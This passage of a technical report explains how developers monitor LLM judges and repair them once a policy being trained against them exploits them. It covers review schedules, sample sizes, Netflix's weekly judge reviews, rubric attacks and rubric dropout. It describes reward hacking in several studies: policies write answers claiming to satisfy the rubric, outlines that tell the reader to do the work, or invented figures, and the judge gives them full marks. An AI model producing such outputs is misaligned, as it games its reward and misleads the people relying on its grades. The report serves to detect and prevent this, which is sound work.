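The experiment also gives a reason to review a recently improved judge. Just before the change, rubric synthesis had reduced the error by 58% compared with the original instructions, but just after it, the error was 12% higher than with those instructions. *PromptOps* suggests that the new rubric may have fitted the earlier replies too closely, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

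### Counting training steps instead of weeks

The developer should schedule expert reviews by training steps rather than by calendar time, and also review any version before release. A policy can learn new exploits only while it is being updated, and a fast run can go through a thousand steps before its first weekly review. In the experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues with deliberately biased judges, all six exploited biases had taken hold between steps 68 and 478.

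Two early projects did collect labels every week, but the labels were for answers from the newest policy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's early chat models against reward models, which they called preference models. Roughly every week, crowdworkers compared answers from the latest policies, and the researchers added those comparisons to the earlier ones, trained new preference models and updated the policies.

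They did this because the preference models became less reliable at high scores, where they had seen few examples, and a policy trained to score well produces answers in that range. The final preference model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the earliest models but only 67% of those from the newest policies, probably because better answers are harder to tell apart.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the fresh comparisons helped because they were fresh or only because they added more data. They trained one policy using about 44,000 early comparisons, and another using the same number drawn equally from early, intermediate and recent models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

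*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes a similar routine. People compared answers in weekly batches, and Meta collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on outputs unlike those it has seen. Meta also kept 1,000 comparisons from each batch out of training to test the reward models.

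Meta has since published a longer record of this kind of work, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It describes 15 versions of a social chat model between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks. After each version, annotators labelled new conversations and the team trained new reward models. One type of reward model guided training, and the team used both that type and a second to choose the next version, so a policy that exploited only the first was less likely to be chosen. However, the annotators judged how engaging the answers were, which is different from expert adjudication.

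None of these projects compared different intervals. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did study repeated labelling under controlled conditions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the newest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model, and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. Exploitation of the reward model tended to decrease from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels.

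These results support both collecting fresh labels and keeping the old ones. They don't show that 6,000 steps is a good interval, because every round used the same interval. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and a larger reward model replaced the human labellers, so the labels were more consistent than human labels would be.

Steps are an imperfect unit too, since a higher learning rate changes the policy more at each step. A developer can instead use the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same outputs, to measure how far the policy has moved. Both Bai et al. and Wolf et al. tracked it. A review could then be due whenever the policy has moved a set distance from the version the experts last saw.

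A warning sign can justify an earlier review. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained the policy with only one of the two models. Both models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which would have been a good time to ask for labels.

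Evenly spaced reviews seem safer than reviews that grow further apart as training continues, unless the developer has good evidence from similar runs. A policy often learns most at the beginning, which is a reason to review more often then, but exploitation can start late. If reviews came at steps 100, 200, 400 and 800, a bias that began at step 478 could spread for more than 300 steps before the experts saw it.

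### A weekly review at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, August 2026) gives the most detailed account of regular reviews for a deployed LLM judge. Netflix generates short explanations of why it recommends a title, usually by comparing it with something the member has watched. Three judges each check one essential criterion. If an explanation fails, the generator receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. Netflix drops any explanation that still fails.

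During a five-week test on tens of millions of members, the judges checked hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. People reviewed about 300 of them, drawn from three strata: explanations that passed first time, passed after revision, or were dropped by Netflix. The strata stayed the same each week to keep the results comparable. The sample favored newer titles because the judges were more likely to make mistakes on them.

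Another reason to sample revised explanations separately is that the generator has rewritten them in response to the judge's objections, so they may be more likely to satisfy the judge without being good. This pressure is much weaker than the pressure training creates, but experts can look for the same signs.

At least three trained raters reviewed each explanation, and the majority verdict became the reference label. Kong and colleagues then calculated three statistics for each judge: sensitivity, specificity, and the share of rejected explanations that the judge also rejected for the same reason as the raters. They calculated the same statistics for each rater and required

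judge's result ≥ raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' results

The limit is therefore lower in weeks when the explanations are hard to judge, because the raters disagree more. Netflix applied it to the whole sample and separately to new titles. If a result fell below the limit, the judge's rubric would be revised, and a person would have to approve the new version before use. Netflix would keep the old rubric in case the new one was worse.

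The adjustment could make a bad judge look acceptable if poor training or a vague guideline causes the raters to disagree. Suppose three raters have specificities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Their average is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the limit is 0.60, and the judge in the worked example would just pass. With specificities of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78, the average would be the same but the limit would be 0.76, and the judge would fail by a wide margin. A standard deviation calculated from only three raters is also unreliable, so it would be sensible to set a minimum that applies however much the raters disagree.

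Every judge stayed above the limit on every statistic in every weekly sample, including on new titles, so Netflix never had to revise a rubric because of an alert. This is encouraging, but five weeks is a short time, and because there were no alerts, the automatic response to them has only been tested offline.

The reviewers still found problems that the statistics didn't reveal. In some borderline cases, the right verdict depended on how confidently the explanation was worded. Other problems were concentrated in particular genres. For example, two stand-up specials could have similar tags but come from very different cultural contexts, which made them a poor comparison. Other explanations met every essential criterion but were confusing or oddly phrased.

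A judge and a rater who follow the same incomplete guideline can agree on all of these. When a problem kept coming up, Netflix's writing experts changed the guideline, which the raters use directly and which is the basis for the judges' rubrics. There were no alerts, so if Netflix had called people in only after an alert, nobody would have read these explanations. This is the best argument for keeping some reviews on a fixed schedule and for asking reviewers to write comments as well as verdicts.

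### How many labels does each review need?

A frequent review is of limited use if it is too small to detect the change that matters. Suppose the developer in the worked example wants to know whether the judge's false-positive rate has risen from 0.40 to 0.50 since the last review. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If both reviews are the same size, each one needs

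(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.40)² ≈ 385

unacceptable outputs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Only 40% of outputs are unacceptable, so each review needs about 385 / 0.40 ≈ 960 random outputs.

A review of 100 random outputs would contain only about 40 unacceptable ones. It would have about a 15% chance of detecting a rise in the rate to 0.50, and the rate would have to reach about 0.70 for an 80% chance of detection. The earlier example of exploitation involved a change of that size, so 100 labels could reveal a similar collapse but would usually miss a moderate decline.

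The developer can do better with a proportional sample stratified by the judge's verdict.

| Expert labels per review | Unacceptable outputs among them | Detectable rate, simple random sample | Detectable rate, stratified by verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 120 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 200 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 960 | 385 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The last two columns give the false-positive rate that the review would have an 80% chance of distinguishing from 0.40. Stratifying almost halves the number of labels needed to detect a rise to 0.50, from 960 to about 490. The figures for 100 labels are approximate because so few of the outputs are unacceptable.

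The test needs more expert labels as the policy improves. If 90% of outputs were acceptable, a simple random sample would need 3,850 labels to include 385 unacceptable outputs. But a small sample would still reveal severe exploitation. In the earlier example of repeated training rounds, the judge's false-positive rate reached 0.93 by round 4, when about 90% of outputs were acceptable. A review of 100 outputs would find about ten unacceptable ones, and the judge would have passed nine of them instead of the expected four. The developer could then stop training before the outputs got worse.

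Suppose the experts can label 5,000 outputs a year. Fifty weekly reviews of 100 outputs would reveal a collapse quickly, but could miss a rise to 0.50 for months. Testing every week at the 5% level would also give two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed, unless the developer used a test that stays valid under repeated checking. Five reviews of 1,000 outputs would detect that rise, but it could go unnoticed for ten weeks between reviews.

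A reasonable compromise is to label 50 outputs a week, stratified by the judge's verdict, and save the other 2,500 labels for five larger reviews, each prompted by a new judge, policy or task type, or by a warning sign. The weekly reviews could detect a rise to about 0.70, and the larger ones a rise to 0.50 if compared with an equally large review. While a policy is training against the judge, the developer should hold the smaller reviews after a set number of training steps instead of weekly.

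## What can be done once a judge is being exploited?

In the worked example, fresh expert labels show that the judge now passes 70% of unacceptable outputs, up from 40%. It wrongly passes 2,800 of 10,000 outputs, and further training would probably increase that number. The developer should pause the run, because every training step rewards the exploit, and then find out whether the problem is in the judge, the rubric or the reference labels.

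### Retuning the judge

The new labels include many outputs that fooled the judge, so the developer can rewrite the judge's prompt until it scores them correctly. *PromptOps* gives a rough idea of how much accuracy this recovers, using a program that rewrote a judge's prompt as human scores arrived. The table shows how much three methods reduced the judge's average error, compared with the original prompt, on one of the three kinds of test stream.

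| Judge and rewriting method | Before the mix of replies changed | Just after | After the next rewrite | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, new rubric | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, new instructions and examples | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemma 4, new rules and examples | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |

Across all the streams, the 12 combinations of judge and method lost ground after the change, but all were ahead of the original prompt again by the end. Most didn't regain their earlier lead, perhaps partly because of the choice of labels. By default, the first rewrite after the change learned from replies 164 to 265, half of which came from before the change, and the program chose among candidate prompts using even older replies. A developer dealing with exploitation should therefore include plenty of outputs from the current policy in both steps.

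The replies in this experiment didn't adapt to the judge. If the policy resumes training, that training will start to favor any replies that exploit the new prompt's weaknesses, so the recovery could fade sooner in practice.

A developer who controls the judge's weights can retrain it instead, but the judge may then get worse at older cases. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with replay, which mixes a small number of older cases into each round of training. The method estimates how reliable a new verdict is from the judge's activations, the internal numbers it computes just before giving a verdict. The estimate is based on the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong past verdicts of the same kind. Training puts extra weight on correcting wrong verdicts that looked unreliable, and the replay memory keeps cases where the reliability estimate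 was furthest off, such as wrong verdicts that looked reliable.

The researchers tested this on a private auditing task at Amazon, with about 65,000 human-verified past cases followed by four batches of new ones. These are the results for a judge with 8 billion parameters:

| Treatment of the judge | Critical cases caught, earlier test set | Critical cases caught, later test set |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 85.8% | 65.7% |
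| Ordinary periodic retraining | 72.5% | 57.6% |
| Retraining with VERA | 86.0% | 72.7% |

Ordinary retraining had mixed effects. It raised the judge's F1 score on the later set from 0.588 to 0.640, which implies that the share of its "critical" verdicts that were right rose from about 53% to 72%. But the judge also called fewer cases critical and missed more of those that were. That would be a bad trade for a safety check, though a reasonable one if false alarms cause serious problems.

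VERA also caught more critical cases than the other methods when the judge had 14 billion parameters. But it requires access to activations, which rules out most commercial judges. Judges that Xu and colleagues adapted on public chat comparisons lost accuracy on another benchmark's safety questions, so replay didn't preserve all of their earlier accuracy. None of these tests involved a policy training against the judge.

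### Why tuning labels can't certify the result

A retuned judge will usually do well on the labels used to tune it, even if it has not improved on anything else. Wahi's code-quality judge may be an example, since it did much better on its 15 tuning directories than on the full suite.

Choosing among several versions creates a similar problem. The rubric-writing method in *PromptOps* compares 13 prompts at each rewrite. Suppose each prompt gives the right verdict on 78% of outputs and their mistakes are unrelated. On a set of 100 labels, the highest-scoring prompt would typically get about 85% right, so the developer would see a seven-point gain that was only luck.

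The developer can avoid this by dividing the labels before tuning starts. Of 500 labels from a random sample of current outputs, 200 could go to tuning, 100 to choosing among versions and 200 to a final test. All the answers to one prompt belong in the same part, because they tend to share mistakes. Whoever edits the judge's prompt shouldn't see the test outputs. Failures that users reported or experts found by searching can go into the tuning part, but the test part has to stay random.

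A test part of 200 outputs would contain about 80 unacceptable ones. If the retuned judge passed 40% of those, the 95% interval would run from about 29% to 51%. The whole interval is well below 70%, but the judge could still be ten points worse than in January. The 120 acceptable outputs matter too, because a judge can reduce its mistaken passes just by failing almost everything.

If the judge fails the test and the developer tunes it again, the next test needs fresh labels because the old test result has influenced the new version. Corrections such as PPI++ should also use only test labels, because the judge's error rates would look too low on the tuning labels.

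Regular reviews can supply test labels without extra labeling if the developer tests the judge on each new batch before tuning on it. *PromptOps* measured its errors in this order. Xu and colleagues instead reserved their later test set of 894 cases for the final evaluation.

### Requiring evidence from the judge

A judge that returns only true or false for each criterion can give credit without finding anything in the answer to justify it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, saw this when training small models on science questions. They first taught a policy to imitate answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained it with reinforcement learning against a Qwen3-32B judge. After 600 steps, many answers described themselves instead of answering the question. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the policy wrote that it had provided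 one, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks but gave 0.648 to another policy's answer that contained actual formulas.

The researchers examined 4,096 answers from step 600, which had an average score of 0.830. A keyword search flagged 3,082 of them for mentioning the rubric or claiming to be correct. The same judge regraded only those answers, with instructions to ignore unsupported claims and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion about content. The average for all 4,096 answers fell to 0.422. Since the other 1,014 scores stayed the same, the flagged answers lost about 0.54 on average. A program then removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading or only asked for an answer, which lowered the overall average to 0.404.

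No person graded these answers, so 0.422 could be too low. A second policy, trained to match the larger model's word probabilities on its own answers, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This doesn't show that the stricter instructions are fair to good answers, because the search had flagged only 1.7% of this policy's answers for regrading.

Wang and colleagues regraded answers that the policy had already learned to write. A policy trained against the stricter instructions from the start might have found another way to exploit the judge. Another of their runs hints at this. When they stopped telling the larger model to maximise its rubric score in the examples it wrote, the policy learned to produce outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, and the judge gave it 30 points out of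 30. Regrading the suspected outlines lowered that run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Requiring the judge to quote the answer when it gives credit should help most with credit for things the answer never stated, which made up about a third of the mistaken credits that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed. Quotations don't catch false statements. If the policy in the worked example invents a statistic, the judge can still quote it, so the judge would also have to find the figure in a source.

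### Attacking the rubric to find its gaps

A rubric may also fail to ask for something that matters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a rubric that checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, and so passes an answer that places Paris in Asia. Their method, RubricArmor, searches for such gaps before training:

1. A language model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect.
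2. A judge grades the answer against the rubric. If it gets full marks, a separate check confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers the quality.
3. The model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

The cycle runs up to seven times. The researchers then tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs from existing benchmarks, which record the better answer in each pair. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. The figure was 71.7% when the model only described possible defects without writing a bad answer. A developer whose judge is being exploited has real outputs that the judge passed and experts rejected, and these should make better test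 cases than invented ones.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies with the rubrics. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures, but eight of those leads were under one point. The comparison covers finished policies, so it offers only indirect evidence that exploitation decreased. In the main tests, one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects and revised the rubrics. A defect it can't recognise would therefore stay in the rubric, and an expert would need to look for it.

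*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how often model-written rubrics reward a dishonest answer. Each task comes with documents that don't support the conclusion the question demands. One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", which wrongly treats a lack of trials as proof of no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

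Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks. A rubric counted as exploited if the attacking answer scored at least as high as the honest one and violated a certificate, a written statement of what the documents do and don't allow. This happened on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on the model. On 45 hard tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on those 45, but the check for violations used the same certificates, so this result follows partly from how exploitation was measured.

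Telling the models to reward faithful use of evidence helped only somewhat. The rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and both drops could be due to chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, 27 tasks had some rubrics that failed and some that did not. Developers should therefore test each rubric, even if the model that wrote it has a good record.

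The reference in this study came mainly from models. Claude Opus 5 decided whether each answer violated its certificate, one of the researchers inspected all the certificates, and a human check agreed on 38 of 40 cases. When Qin and colleagues had other models check the same 45 attacking answers, the exploitation rate was 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 33% with Opus 5. Both also flagged all 15 answers that Opus 5 had flagged, so the problem seems real, but its size is uncertain.

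### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric but randomly leaves out some of its criteria at each training step. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If a policy learns a template that satisfies only "well organised", the template earns no reward whenever that criterion is left out. The method adds almost no overhead because the judge already grades the full list in one call.

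The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger reference judge, again without human labels. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies on separate benchmarks.

| Training | Best score during the run | Average, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
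| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, dropping about 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

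Rubrics often state the same requirement twice, so the researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together. This raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, most settings had only one run. The 4-billion-parameter medical policy had two, and ordinary dropout scored 26.2% in one and 23.1% in the other, a difference larger than many of the gains. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout also beat the grouped version. The large gain in science is more convincing than the small ones in medicine.

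### A stronger judge, a new rule or an earlier policy

Using a stronger judge greatly reduced mistaken credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. The main obstacle is price. *Rubric Dropout* used its stronger judge only for periodic checks because it cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge. A cheaper option is to send the stronger judge only the answers that a keyword search or a second judge flags as suspicious. The developer would also have to measure the new judge's error rates.

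A rule is the quickest repair if the exploit has a recognisable form. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,800 mistaken passes in the worked example contain a phrase claiming that the answer meets all criteria, and that 1% of the good answers do too. Rejecting every output with the phrase would reduce the false-positive rate from 0.70 to 0.325 and sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.89. J would rise from 0.20 to about 0.57, which is higher than in January. But the gain might not last once training resumed. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, another soon replaced it. Rules can also reject legitimate answers. Wang and colleagues detected outlines by searching for at least five bullet points starting with words like "Discuss" or "Provide", which could also flag good practical advice.

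Going back to an earlier version of the policy undoes damage that none of these changes can reverse alone. In the science run without dropout, the policy's best version scored 67.5%, but by step 600 the score had fallen to about 46%. That best version also scored ten points higher than the average late in the run with dropout. The developer loses any training done since the chosen version. They also need saved versions and a trustworthy way to choose among them, which the training judge can't provide.

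Restarting training with the same judge and rubric would probably produce the same exploit. The developer may also have to return to a stage before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues suspect that their policy first learned to claim compliance from the larger model's example answers. If so, only replacing those examples would remove the source of the behavior.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

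To decide where to start, experts can reread a sample of the outputs that the judge passed and they rejected.

| Failure | What the experts find | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Judge error | A criterion covers the defect, but the judge marked it as met | Require quotations, then retune or replace the judge |
| Missing criterion | The judge applied every criterion correctly, but the output is still bad | Add or clarify a criterion and relabel the outputs it affects |
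| Wrong reference label | On a second review, the judge's verdict turns out to be right | Correct the label and recalculate the judge's error rates |

If the rubric is missing a criterion, a stronger judge won't help, because it will apply the same incomplete rubric more faithfully. Dropout can't supply the missing criterion either. Rolling back limits the damage from both judge errors and missing criteria while the developer works on a repair.

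The experts' labels need checking before any retuning, or the judge will learn the experts' mistakes. Qin and colleagues found such a mistake in one of their own certificates. It accepted a flat statement that vitamin D doesn't reduce mortality, although the documents were inconclusive and contained a significant result pointing the other way. They corrected the certificate and confirmed that the check now rejected the statement.

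Correcting the expert labels may lower the judge's measured false-positive rate without solving the problem. Suppose the 500 labels in the worked example include 200 rejections, and the judge passed 140 of those outputs. If a second review finds that 40 of the 140 were acceptable, the false-positive rate falls from 0.70 to 100 out of 160, or about 0.63. That is still far above January's 0.40, provided that the January labels hold up to the same review.
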